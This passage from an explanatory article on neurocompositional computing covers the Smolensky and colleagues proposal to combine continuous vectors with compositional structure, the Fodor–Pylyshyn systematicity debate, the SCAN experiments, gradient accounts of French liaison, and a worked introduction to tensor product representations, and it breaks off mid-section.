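# Neurocompositional Computing: A Proposal to Combine Compositional Structure and Continuous Vectors in Deep Learning

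## What is neurocompositional computing, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Neurocompositional computing is a proposed kind of computation that handles information both as continuous numbers, as artificial neural networks do, and as structures of reusable parts, as grammar, logic and computer programs do. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Neurocompositional computing*, argued that human-level intelligence needs both properties in the same system. They also used the idea to help explain AI's progress this century, which is usually credited to more computing power and more data. They accepted that these contributed, but argued that the most successful networks had also acquired a limited form of compositional structure, which nobody had recognised as such.

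The article appeared in *AI Magazine*. Its authors are Paul Smolensky of Johns Hopkins University and Microsoft Research, R. Thomas McCoy of Johns Hopkins, Roland Fernandez and Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft Research, and Matthew Goldrick, a linguist at Northwestern University. The same five wrote a longer tutorial for newcomers, *Neurocompositional computing in human and machine intelligence* (2022), which Microsoft published as a technical report. They promised AI systems "more robust, accurate, and comprehensible" than the neural networks of the time.

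### What vectors do well, and what symbols do well

A neural network holds information as lists of numbers called activation vectors. Each vector lists the activations of a group of units, which are very simplified neurons. The units sit in layers. A unit computes its activation by multiplying each activation from the layer below by the strength of the connection, called a weight, adding up the products, and passing the sum through a simple function such as a threshold. The input vector produces a vector at the next layer, which produces another, until the vector at the last layer encodes the output.

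A learning algorithm sets the network's weights during training. For each of a great many examples, it compares the network's output with the correct output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This method depends on the weights being real numbers. A very small change in a weight makes a very small change in the output, so the algorithm can work out which way to move each weight, even those deep in the network. A symbol can't be changed slightly, so the algorithm would have no direction in which to move it.

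Real numbers also help after training. A vector gives the coordinates of a point in a space, and training tends to place words that occur in similar contexts at nearby points. In an example from Smolensky and colleagues, the vectors for "lock" and "fasten" are close, with one beginning (2.4, 1.7) and the other (2.1, 1.7). The network will process the two vectors in roughly the same way, so what it has learned about "lock" carries over to "fasten" without further training. The authors' Continuity Principle is the general requirement that a system encode and process information as real numbers that can vary by arbitrarily small amounts.

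In a symbol structure, by contrast, meaning depends on how the parts are grouped. The English word "unlockable", for example, has two meanings because its parts can be grouped in two ways. In [un [lock able]], "lock" and "-able" combine to mean "possible to lock", and "un-" negates the result, so a door without a bolt is unlockable in this sense. In [[un lock] able], "un-" and "lock" combine to mean the reverse of locking, and "-able" turns this into "possible to unlock", which is true of any door whose key is at hand. In both cases, a reader works out the inner bracket first and uses the result to interpret the outer one.

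The Compositionality Principle requires a system to encode complex information in structures built from simpler parts, and to process such a structure by combining the results for the parts. The one-sentence version in the tutorial covers only the encoding. The article adds the processing requirement, which is useful because it lets a finite stock of parts serve an unlimited number of new cases. For example, someone who knows "lock" and "-able" can interpret "lockable" the first time they see it. The principle also applies outside language. A reasoner can conclude "if it rains I will need to charge my car" from "if it rains I will drive" and "if I drive I will need to charge my car", and the same step works for any three statements in those positions.

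Symbols, however, are rigid. A symbol either is an A or is not, and it either stands first in a sequence or does not. In a purely symbolic program, "lock" and "fasten" are separate symbols, and nothing that holds of one extends to the other unless a programmer adds the link. Smolensky and colleagues therefore describe the two kinds of computing as having complementary strengths. Vectors readily extend knowledge about "lock" to "fasten" but not to "lockable", and the reverse is true of symbols. This example is an illustration, not an experiment. "Lockable" has appeared many times in the data of a language model trained on much of the internet, so the interesting question is how the model handles combinations that were not in that data.

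### The Central Paradox of Cognition

The brain is a network of neurons, so the mind ought to be a neural computer. Yet since antiquity, the precise descriptions of what minds do, from Sanskrit grammar to formal logic, have described discrete structures and rules for rearranging them, and these descriptions fit human behaviour well. The mind therefore seems to be both a neural computer and a computer of discrete structures, a puzzle the authors call the Central Paradox of Cognition.

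Smolensky and colleagues use "neurocompositional" to describe a single kind of computation that satisfies both principles at once, in the same encodings. They reject a hybrid with a neural module for fuzzy work and a symbolic module for structured work because, they argue, the same encodings obey both principles in central areas of cognition. Their proposal depends on vectors being able to hold structures of parts. For this it uses the tensor product representation (TPR), which Smolensky published in 1990. A TPR multiplies a vector for each part with a vector for the position it occupies and adds up the products.

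The puzzle now arises for machines as well as brains. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that large language models compute only with vectors, yet do very well at arithmetic, logic, computer code and language, which researchers used to think required symbols.

### The charge of 1988

The paradox goes back to a 1980s dispute over connectionism, a movement that proposed neural networks as models of the mind. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that this could not work. They began with a property they called systematicity, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is intrinsically connected to the ability to understand certain others. Any native English speaker who can say that John loves the girl can also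 say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorising a huge phrase book might be able to say only one of these, since any page of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. The obvious explanation is that speakers build both sentences from the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the same argument about thought. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must share parts, and mental representations must have internal structure. They held that connectionist representations had none. Their example was a network code with one feature for "John as the one who loves" and a separate feature for "John as the one loved". Nothing in such a code relates these two features more closely to each other than to "has a handle", so it does not explain why a mind that has one should have the other. They concluded that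 the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, though it might be one at a lower level, where the network merely serves as the hardware for a symbolic machine.

*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) presents the argument as a dilemma. Either neural networks fail to reproduce systematic behaviour, or they succeed only by implementing a symbolic system and so add nothing to the theory of the mind. The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1993 that the first half would rule out too much. It relies on basic features of neural networks, which a network that implements a symbolic machine also has. By the same reasoning, that network would lack systematicity too, which no party to the dispute believes. Robert Hadley added in 1997 that a symbolic machine does not guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can program one that lacks it.

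Smolensky agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn that systematic thought needs representations with parts, and he tried to build neural networks that had them without copying a symbolic computer. Neurocompositional computing is the later form of this approach, based on the view that the structure does not have to be discrete.

### Turning the charge into a test

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued from what speakers can obviously do, without testing any networks. Later researchers measured how well networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalisation. They trained a network on examples that together contained every part but left out certain combinations, then tested it on those combinations.

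*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a small artificial language, SCAN. A network reads a command in simplified English and must produce the matching sequence of actions. For the command "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct output is LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. "Opposite left" means turning left twice before the action, "thrice" means doing the action three times, and "and" means doing the first part and then the second. The language has thirteen words, six actions and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct output. Anyone who knows what each word contributes can carry out all of the commands.

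Lake and Baroni tried 180 designs of recurrent network, then the standard type for language, which reads a sentence one word at a time. When they trained on a random 80% of the commands and tested on the rest, the best design got 99.8% right. The test commands were new, but their parts had all appeared in similar combinations during training. Next they trained on every command that needs at most 22 actions and tested on the longer ones, which need 24 to 48. The best design got 20.8% right. The networks failed partly because they stopped too soon. When the experimenters forced the output to the right length, the score rose, but only to 60.2%.

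The third experiment comes closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. In training, the networks saw "jump" only on its own, but they saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. They then had to carry out commands like "jump twice", and the best design scored 1.2%. When the isolated command was "turn left" instead, the score was 90.3%. The networks had more evidence about how the action LTURN is used, because it also occurs in the outputs of many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only in the output of "jump" itself.

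The vectors inside one of the failing networks show what went wrong. In their experiment, Lake and Baroni measured how closely the vectors for different commands point in the same direction, on a scale where 1 means exactly the same. The nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network generalises between commands with similar vectors, and training had left "jump" without a close neighbour, so the network could not get from "run twice" to "jump twice", the same failure as in the earlier example of "lock" and "lockable". A system with a rule for "twice" would not have needed the two verbs to have similar vectors.

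Lake and Baroni raise the objection that a network trained on "jump" only in isolation has little evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. So they added some combined "jump" commands to the training data. With 8 of them the network got 38.3% of the remaining combinations right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but only gradually and with many examples, whereas a rule would have applied to every combination at once. Even a network that had done well on "turn left" failed in odd places. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

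### Transformers and the three generations

The 2017 SCAN results come from recurrent networks trained from scratch on one tiny language. The large language models that came later use a different design, the Transformer, which was also introduced in 2017.

A Transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. It then processes all positions in parallel, which avoids the basic recurrent network's need to sum up the whole sentence in a single vector. Information passes between positions through a mechanism called attention. As Russin and colleagues explain it, the network multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, such as the direct object of a verb. The key represents the kind of information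 the position offers, and the value is the content itself. The better a query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value passes to the query's position. The network learns what the queries and keys pick out during training, rather than having the designer specify it.

Each position also has a running vector known as the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector but adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule, which in simplified notation reads

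$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention, and $m_\ell$ is the contribution of a second component, a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

For Smolensky and colleagues, attention is where compositional structure enters. The attention weights amount to a graph, with tokens as the nodes and flows of information as the links, and in trained models some of the links roughly match the relations between words that linguists describe. In the authors' view this is real compositional structure but too little of it. They sort networks into generations accordingly:

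- First-generation (1G) networks have limited built-in compositional structure, as Transformers do, and as do the convolutional networks used for images, which analyse a picture by combining analyses of its patches.
- Second-generation (2G) networks build explicit TPRs, so that the structure itself is written into the activation vectors and later layers can use it.
- Third-generation (3G) networks, which were still a plan in 2022, are to exploit TPRs fully, for instance by placing one structure inside another, as [lock able] sits inside [un [lock able]].

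The recurrent networks in the SCAN experiments fall before the first generation. The authors' numbering reflects their prediction that networks with more compositional structure will do better. It does not track what the industry later built. The language models that McCoy and colleagues examined in 2026, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, are Transformers and so still belong to the first generation.

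In the 2022 promise, "robust" mainly means better compositional generalisation, so a 2G network should handle new combinations better and need fewer examples to do so. "Accurate" means higher scores on practical tasks such as captioning images or solving maths word problems. "Comprehensible" is the most ambitious promise. According to the tutorial, people will be able to diagnose a network's errors by interpreting its internal states, and to control the network by changing those states directly. One of these promises could be met without the others, since a network might generalise very well and remain opaque.

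Later work has also changed the comparison behind the third promise. In 2022, the comparison was between networks with built-in TPRs and ordinary networks that were hard to interpret. McCoy and colleagues have since found that TPRs closely approximate the internal vectors of ordinary language models not designed to contain them. If this holds up widely, it supports the theory that intelligent systems need such structure, but it weakens the case for building the structure in by hand.

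## Must one system satisfy both principles at once?

Smolensky and colleagues base their case on the failures of 20th-century AI, which in their view came from satisfying one principle while violating the other. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Symbolic AI fell short of human intelligence because its encodings were too rigid.
2. Early neural AI fell short because it failed on new combinations of familiar parts.
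3. In central areas of human cognition, a single encoding is both structured and graded, meaning that its parts can be present to any degree.
4. Therefore, a system that gives structured work to a symbolic module and graded work to a neural module cannot reproduce human intelligence.

The case against hybrids depends on the third premise. The first two don't rule out a hybrid, because if symbols and vectors are each good at what the other is bad at, the obvious remedy is to use both.

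### Rigid symbols and early networks

Discrete categories often don't fit language. Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, gives the example of "the frightened child", where "frightened" can be a verb form (something frightened the child) or an adjective (the child feels fright). People who label text by part of speech often allow a word more than one label because they sometimes can't decide. Word meaning is even harder to capture with discrete categories. Researchers built large resources by hand, such as the lexical database WordNet, but according to Boleda they could not model word meaning at scale until they turned to vectors.

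This history is consistent with the first premise but doesn't prove it. Vector methods introduced both continuity and learning from huge amounts of text, so the older systems may have failed partly because people had to write them by hand. Some formal linguists also now use probabilities to make symbolic systems less rigid. Smolensky and colleagues can answer that continuity makes deep learning possible. But a program can also learn probabilities for discrete rules, so rigidity explains only part of the older systems' failure.

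The SCAN experiments are good evidence for the second premise, although those networks did improve when their training included more combinations. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (Momeni, Fried and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a small recurrent network of a type dating from 1997. The network had learned to repeat the 30,000 most frequent English words sound by sound, and it also correctly repeats 97.25% of invented words that follow English sound patterns. These words are new combinations of familiar parts, and nobody built a symbolic structure into the network. The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form: early designs needed training data that densely covered the possible combinations.

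### The t in "petit ami"

The main example for the third premise comes from French. "Petit ami" and "petit copain" both literally mean "little friend". Speakers leave the t of "petit" silent before "copain" but pronounce it before "ami", where it begins the first syllable of the second word (pe-ti-ta-mi). Linguists call a consonant that is silent before some words and pronounced before others, like this t, a liaison consonant. The three productive ones in French are t, z and n.

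Phonologists have long disagreed about which word the t belongs to. On one view, which matches the spelling, speakers store it at the end of "petit" in a deficient form and pronounce it only when the next syllable needs an opening consonant. On the other, which matches the syllable boundaries, they store several versions of the second word ("tami", "zami", "nami" and plain "ami"), and the preceding word determines which one they use.

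The first view is simpler, but the second explains some errors better. French children of about 20 months use "tami", "zami" and "nami" more or less interchangeably. In a reading study, high-school students put in a wrong consonant 81 times, always z, t or n. If the consonant belonged only to the first word, there would be no reason to expect the wrong ones to come from this small set.

Smolensky and Goldrick (2016) propose in *Gradient Symbolic Representations in Grammar* that the t belongs partly to both words. They give each stored sound an activity, a number for how strongly it is present. An ordinary sound has activity 1. The t at the end of "petit" has 0.5, and "ami" begins with a blend of t, z and n at 0.3 each. When the two words meet, the weak t's merge and their activities add up to 0.8.

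Whether speakers pronounce the t depends on a score called Harmony, which adds up rewards and penalties. Pronouncing a t with total activity $a$ costs 10 points per unit of activity that it lacks and earns 2 points per unit that it has. It earns another point because the stored beginning of "ami" then falls at the beginning of a syllable, and loses 0.7 for merging two sounds into one. Leaving the t out costs 0.9, because a syllable then starts with a vowel. Speakers therefore pronounce it when

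$$-10(1-a) + 2a + 1 - 0.7 > -0.9$$

which is true when $a$ is above about 0.73. Before a consonant the threshold rises to 0.84, because the t would have to close a syllable and would no longer fill a gap. These two thresholds cover the basic cases:

| Phrase | t from first word | t from second word | Total | Threshold | Do speakers pronounce the t? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| petit ami | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.73 | Yes |
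| petit copain | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.84 | No |
| petit héros | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.73 | No |
| joli ami | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.73 | No |
| petite copine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 | Yes |

("Héros" belongs to a class of words that start with a vowel sound but block liaison. In this account, they have no weak consonants stored at the front.)

An activity of 0.5 means that a t is weakly present, not that it has a 50% chance of being present. Both weak t's are present at once, and the outcome depends on their sum. If the activities were probabilities, the speaker would have a full t in one word or the other on each occasion. The example therefore bears on the third premise, which a rule with a probability attached would not satisfy.

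Smolensky and Goldrick list 14 patterns in French liaison and say that no earlier account covers them all. For instance, speakers pronounce the t of "huit" (eight) at the end of a phrase but not the t of "petit". The gradient account gives the two t's activities of 0.6 and 0.5, on either side of a threshold of 0.59. It also explains the students' errors. Since z and n are already weakly present at the front of "ami", a slip to one of them scores better than a slip to a consonant such as p.

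However, the account has a lot of freedom to fit the data. Smolensky and Goldrick set the weights by hand, and the fuller analysis uses nine thresholds. They also put aside disputes over whether all the reported patterns are real. The account does exclude some patterns, because a consonant strong enough to pass a high threshold must also appear wherever the threshold is lower. In a later paper, *Learning French Liaison with Gradient Symbolic Representations*, simulated learners made errors much like those of French children, so linguists need not set the numbers by hand.

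A more serious difficulty comes from Québec French, where speakers tend to turn t into ts before the vowel i. As *Gradient behavior without gradient underlying representations* points out, a liaison t changes more often than a t that always ends a word, but less often than one that always begins a word. The gradient account predicts that a liaison t should change more often than a word-initial t, because its half-and-half t is weaker than a full one and weaker sounds should change more easily.

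A rival account gets the right order with ordinary, all-or-none sounds. It assumes that speakers keep each word close to how they say it in isolation. The word "trente" (thirty) ends in a plain t in isolation, which discourages the change to ts. "Petit" has no final t in isolation, so a liaison t is freer to change. But the change also weakens the i that follows, which makes the second word less like its isolated form, and this discourages the change somewhat. A word-initial t is already ts in isolation, so keeping the word close to its isolated form doesn't discourage ts there.

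The rival account doesn't by itself explain why speakers use liaison more often in some phrases than in others, and its rules also have numerical strengths. Liaison is therefore decent evidence that grammar involves continuous quantities. It is weaker evidence for the third premise, which requires these quantities to belong to the stored sounds.

### Looking for roles and fillers in the brain

Brain recordings could test the premise more directly. In "the cat chased the dog", the cat is the agent (the one who acts) and the dog is the patient (the one acted upon). Smolensky calls these positions roles and the elements that fill them fillers. If the brain uses role-filler encodings, "cat as agent" and "cat as patient" should produce different patterns of activity.

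Steven Frankland and Joshua Greene looked for such patterns in 2015 with fMRI, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow. According to *A Model for Structured Information Representation in Neural Networks of the Brain*, their first experiment showed that a simple classifier could use activity in a region of the left temporal lobe to distinguish sentences like "the truck hit the ball" and "the ball hit the truck". Their second experiment found two neighbouring areas in that region, one carrying information about the agent and the other about the patient. Frankland and Greene compared these areas to the data registers of a computer, each holding the current value of one variable.

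Separate registers for the two roles would give the brain a fairly conventional structure. Lalisse and Smolensky (2021), in *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, reanalysed the second experiment to see whether the roles share tissue instead. The 25 participants had each read sentences expressing 60 propositions, six times per proposition. The sentences used four nouns (man, girl, dog, cat) and five verbs.

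Lalisse and Smolensky compared two models for predicting the activity in each area. The first used only one role, for example the agent. The second added a pattern for the agent to a pattern for the patient. They fitted both models to sentences with four of the verbs and tested them on sentences with the fifth. Each model had to pick the right noun for a role from four options, and the two-role model was given the noun in the other role. Being given the patient would help identify the agent if an area held both in overlapping patterns, but not if it held only agents.

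Knowing the other role helped only slightly. Guessing would give 25% correct. In the "agent" area, accuracy for patients rose from 25.6% to 26.3%, and in the "patient" area it rose from 26.5% to 27.3%. Both gains were statistically significant, but Lalisse and Smolensky did not correct for the number of comparisons and called the analysis exploratory. Small effects are normal in this kind of work, and those in the original study were no larger.

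The result counts against strictly separate registers, but it is weaker evidence about roles, because an area that registered which two nouns were in the sentence, but not their roles, would also do better with the two-role model. Lalisse and Smolensky tested this by swapping the roles in the fitted model. Across both areas, the patterns for patients still identified agents with 25.9% accuracy, while the patterns for agents identified patients only at about chance. They called the evidence on role-selectivity "equivocal". Their method also assumes that the patterns for the two roles are added together, and it treats "cat as agent" as a single unit. So it can't show whether the brain builds that pattern by combining a vector for "cat" with a vector for "agent", as a TPR would.

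Momeni and colleagues chose a simpler case, the order of sounds in a word. "Gum" and "mug" contain the same three sounds, so a listener's brain must link each sound to its position. They first worked out how their word-repeating network does this. Each new sound shifts the network's state in a direction that depends mostly on the sound. At later positions, the shift gets smaller and its direction rotates. They then edited the state to replace one sound with another, such as turning "ant" into "ast", and checked whether the network produced the new word. Edits that both shrank and rotated the shift worked better than edits that assumed a separate part of the state for each position.

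They then analysed recordings from electrodes placed directly on or in the brains of people listening to 152 short sentences. The data set had 20 participants, and the analysis used 59 electrodes from nine of them, over an area that responds to speech. The change in activity from one sound to the next was smaller later in the word, even after they allowed for later sounds being easier to predict. The changes pointed in similar directions for two consonants or two vowels, but in nearly unrelated directions for a consonant and a vowel.

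This is better evidence for role-filler encoding than the fMRI result, because the researchers could test the network's encoding by changing it but could only observe brain activity. In the brain study, they also compared sounds only as consonants and vowels, and the results support the shrinking but don't establish the rotation. A continuous code for position also doesn't show that one sound can be half in one position and half in another, as the "petit ami" account requires. There is even less evidence for whole sentences. *Neural encoding of semantic structures during sentence production* describes research on how the brain supports sentence-level meaning as having "only just started".

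### The case for hybrids

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis defend hybrids in their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*, where they argue that trustworthy AI needs explicit knowledge and reasoning of the kind symbolic AI offered, alongside deep learning. Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016, are a working example of a hybrid. When the system is asked "what colour is the tie?" about a photograph, a parser first turns the question into a symbolic plan to find the tie and then describe its colour. The system then connects a small network for finding to a small network for describing, in the order of the plan, and these networks process the image. A question with a new structure needs only a new arrangement of the networks.

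Smolensky and colleagues reply that a hybrid works only if cognition separates cleanly into compositional components and continuous ones, but often it doesn't. Boleda gives the example "a group of students is/are crossing the street". English verbs agree with their subjects by a strict rule, and "group" is singular, yet speakers also accept "are" because a group consists of several people. A linguist can add a feature to the symbolic grammar that marks such nouns as plural in meaning. But this brings word meaning into the grammar, and discrete features work worst for word meaning.

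A defender of hybrids could answer that the modules can exchange numbers. For example, a neural module might score how plural "group" is in a given sentence and pass the score to a grammar that weighs it against the rule. The argument doesn't show that this is impossible, but it does raise a practical objection, which is that the more often the modules need to exchange information, the less there is to gain from separating them. Smolensky and Goldrick want to avoid the exchange altogether by using one system that is a neural network at one level of description and a symbolic computation at another.

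Hybrids have since had their most impressive successes in mathematics. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, and Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, report on an AI disproof of the conjecture that OpenAI released in November 2026. The conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. A language model searched for the disproof, and Lean, a separate symbolic program that checks proofs written in a formal language, verified it.

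This doesn't refute the argument, because checking a proof is easy to separate from finding one. Lean can check whether each step follows from the earlier ones without information about how the step was found, so only a formal text has to pass between the two systems. The success does refute any broader claim that hybrids can't do advanced intellectual work.

Pairing a language model with Lean also doesn't fit the kind of hybrid that Smolensky and colleagues criticise, in which one part does the fuzzy work and another does the structured work. Finding a proof takes both a sense of which ideas are promising and long chains of exact reasoning, and the language model has to supply both before Lean has anything to check. A better test of the case against hybrids would be a task that mixes structure and degree throughout, such as ordinary conversation. If a system with separate modules clearly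 beat a single network there, it would seriously weaken the argument.

### Language models as a synthesis

Boleda thinks that ordinary language models may already be the single system the argument calls for. She agrees that language is both regular and messy, and that no area of it is entirely one or the other. But she thinks these models already combine symbolic and distributed processing, and that they learn to do so because language requires it.

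A single network can combine graded and nearly discrete behaviour because it contains nonlinear functions, such as the S-shaped sigmoid. The sigmoid's output changes smoothly for inputs near zero, but is almost exactly one for large positive inputs and almost exactly zero for large negative ones. Training can therefore push some parts of a network towards nearly discrete behaviour and leave others graded.

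Boleda collects evidence that this happens, mostly in grammar. In a pre-Transformer translation system, researchers changed the activation of a single neuron, and the Spanish translation of "the interested parties" switched from "las partes interesadas" to "los partidos interesados", with the article, noun and adjective all changing gender. Another group traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some of its attention components identify the names, others discount the name that occurs twice, and the model outputs the remaining name, "Mary".

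The weak point is Boleda's definition of "near-symbolic" as a small part of a network that is causally involved in handling a single linguistic construction. She admits that it is fuzzy. It also describes specialisation rather than compositionality. A neuron that responds only to past-tense verbs is specialised, but so was the feature for "John as the one who loves" in Fodor and Pylyshyn's example, and their complaint was that such features don't combine. One of her reviewers similarly objected that nobody has yet shown these mechanisms working as symbolic components in a larger sense. The specialisation is also incomplete. About 90% of the attention heads in GPT-2 small serve more than one function, and when researchers disabled some of the heads in the name-completion mechanism, others partly took over.

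The results of McCoy and colleagues come closer to supporting the synthesis view. They approximated a model's vectors with fillers and roles, using sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject. The approximation still worked for sentences in which it was the subject, which is evidence that the vectors contain parts that recombine.

### Human minds and reliable machines

The third premise is about people, so it supports a conclusion about how human minds work. Applying that conclusion to how we should build AI requires a further step. A speech synthesiser could pronounce "petit ami" correctly from a stored list of phrases, however French speakers represent the phrase mentally. Showing that AI must satisfy both principles in the same encodings would require showing that no other design can match human breadth. Smolensky and colleagues offer the record of 20th-century AI as evidence,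 but that record covers only the designs people had tried by then.

Human-level performance and reliability are also different goals. The rigidity of symbols is an advantage in checking a proof, because the checker should either accept or reject each step. An engineer who needs reliability in a narrow domain may therefore have good reason to violate the Continuity Principle in part of the system. For broader tasks, evidence from the brain can suggest designs to try, but only measured performance can show whether they are more reliable than the alternatives.

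## How can a vector hold a structure of parts?

The simplest way to combine two vectors is to add them, but a sum loses the order. If the vector for "lock" is (1, 2) and the vector for "able" is (3, −1), their sum is (4, 1) whichever comes first. McCoy and colleagues point out that adding word vectors would likewise give "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same encoding.

Neural networks of the 1980s mostly avoided this problem in one of two ways. Some had a separate unit for every element in every position. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English from seven letters at a time, had a unit for each letter in each of the seven places. Such a network needs many units, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint applies to it because its units for an A in first place and an A in second place have nothing in common. Other networks set aside a group of units for each position,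 like the registers of a computer, and copied the element's vector into the group. These networks can't hold a structure that has more positions than there are groups.

In 1987, Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* showed that both designs are special cases of the TPR, which assigns a vector to each position as well as each element.

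### Binding and unbinding

With $f_i$ for the vector of each filler and $r_i$ for the vector of its role, the TPR of a structure is

$$\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product. It multiplies every number in the filler vector by every number in the role vector and sets out the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. The structure [lock able] has two roles, left (L) and right (R). If L is (1, 0) and R is (0, 1), its TPR is

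$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The grid is still a vector, since a network can hold it as the activations of four units. The grid for [able lock] would have the rows (3, 1) and (−1, 2), so the encoding now depends on the order of the parts. To read out the left-hand filler from the original grid, the network multiplies each row by L, number by number, and adds the results. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2, which together make (1, 2), the vector for "lock".

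With these role vectors, the TPR just puts the two words side by side, as registers would. Now change R to (0.6, 0.8), so that the two roles overlap. The grid becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2.8&2.4\\1.4&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and reading it with L returns (2.8, 1.4). This is the vector for "lock" plus 0.6 times the vector for "able". Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, calls such an unwanted contribution an intrusion. Its size depends on how much the two role vectors overlap, which here is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6.

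The network can remove the intrusion by reading with an unbinding vector instead. The unbinding vector for L gives 1 when multiplied with L and 0 when multiplied with R. Here it is (1, −0.75). Applying it to the grid gives 2.8 − 1.8 = 1 and 1.4 + 0.6 = 2, which is exactly "lock". The unbinding vector for R is (0, 1.25), and applying it gives (3, −1), which is exactly "able".

Unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a sum of multiples of the others. If each role also has only one filler, the network can recover every filler without error. At most $k$ role vectors with $k$ numbers each can be linearly independent, so adding a third role to the example would make it impossible to separate all three.

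Beyond that limit, a TPR becomes less accurate but doesn't fail all at once. In 1990 Smolensky calculated what happens when a designer picks role vectors at random, all of length 1 and with $N$ numbers each, and reads with the role vectors themselves. The average intrusion of one role on another is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi(N-1)}}$$

For role vectors with 101 numbers, this is about 0.08. In a structure with about 13 fillers, the intrusions would then add up to the size of the correct filler. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because some intrusions are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel.

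An ordinary network layer can unbind a fixed role because this takes only a weighted sum of activations. Binding is harder because it multiplies one activation by another, and standard units only add weighted inputs. Smolensky proposed units that multiply their inputs. Most networks lack such units, so if they learn TPR-like vectors, they must produce or approximate the products in some other way.

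### The same "lock" in "unlock" and "lockable"

In [un lock], "lock" fills the right-hand role, and in [lock able] it fills the left-hand one. With R as (0.6, 0.8), the two products are

$$\text{lock}\otimes R=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\1.2&1.6\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{lock}\otimes L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

In both grids, the second row is twice the first because both grids contain the filler vector (1, 2). Unbinding returns this vector from either word, so a network can use what it has learned about "lock" in both words. A symbolic program has the same advantage because it uses one symbol in both places. The TPR therefore answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that the parts of a network's encodings have nothing in common.

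However, a network does not have to unbind the vector before processing it. Suppose R is (0, 1) again and a network processes the four numbers of the grid directly. "Lock" on the left then activates only the first column. If "lock" never appears on the right in training, the weights applied to the second column are never trained on it. Smolensky and colleagues acknowledge that their second-generation networks have no explicit bias towards using the separation of fillers from roles, and leave this to the third generation. McCoy and colleagues add that a network may form compositional vectors only for combinations in its training data. If "hedgehog" appeared there only as the subject of a sentence, the network may still make mistakes when "hedgehog" is the object.

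Overlapping roles can help a network carry over some of what it has learned from one position to another. The similarity of two filler-role products, measured by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results, equals the similarity of the fillers times the similarity of the roles. "Lock" and "fasten" on the left therefore have similar encodings if their own vectors are similar, but "lock" on the left and "lock" on the right have similar encodings only if the role vectors L and R overlap. Because this overlap also causes intrusions, a designer has to balance the two effects.

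### Parts that are half present

Since a TPR uses only multiplication and addition, its roles and fillers can come in any proportion. Halfway between L and R is the role ½L + ½R, and binding a sound t to it gives

$$t\otimes\left(\tfrac12 L+\tfrac12 R\right)=\tfrac12\,t\otimes L+\tfrac12\,t\otimes R$$

The t is half present in each place. If t is (4, 2) and the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), reading either role returns (2, 1), which is half of t. Fillers can also blend in a single role, like the weak t, z and n at the start of "ami". A TPR can store the amount of each filler directly, whereas a discrete symbol structure would need an extra number attached to each symbol. Roles can also form a continuum. For a speech signal, each role can be a moment in time, and an integral over time replaces the sum.

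The same freedom creates an ambiguity when one vector holds two structures. The sum of the TPRs for [lock able] and [un tie] equals the sum for [lock tie] and [un able], because both contain "lock" and "un" on the left and "able" and "tie" on the right. In 1990 Smolensky suggested defining roles by neighbours instead of fixed positions. "Lock" would then fill the role "before *able*", and the two sums would differ. Neighbour roles also suit the English past tense, where the form of the ending depends on the last sound of the verb ("weeded", "buzzed", "bussed") and not on how many sounds come before it. But they fail when the same element appears more than once between the same neighbours. The mathematics works for any set of roles, so a designer has to choose them on other grounds.

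### Structures inside structures

To encode [un [lock able]], a TPR treats the whole encoding of [lock able] as the filler of the right-hand role:

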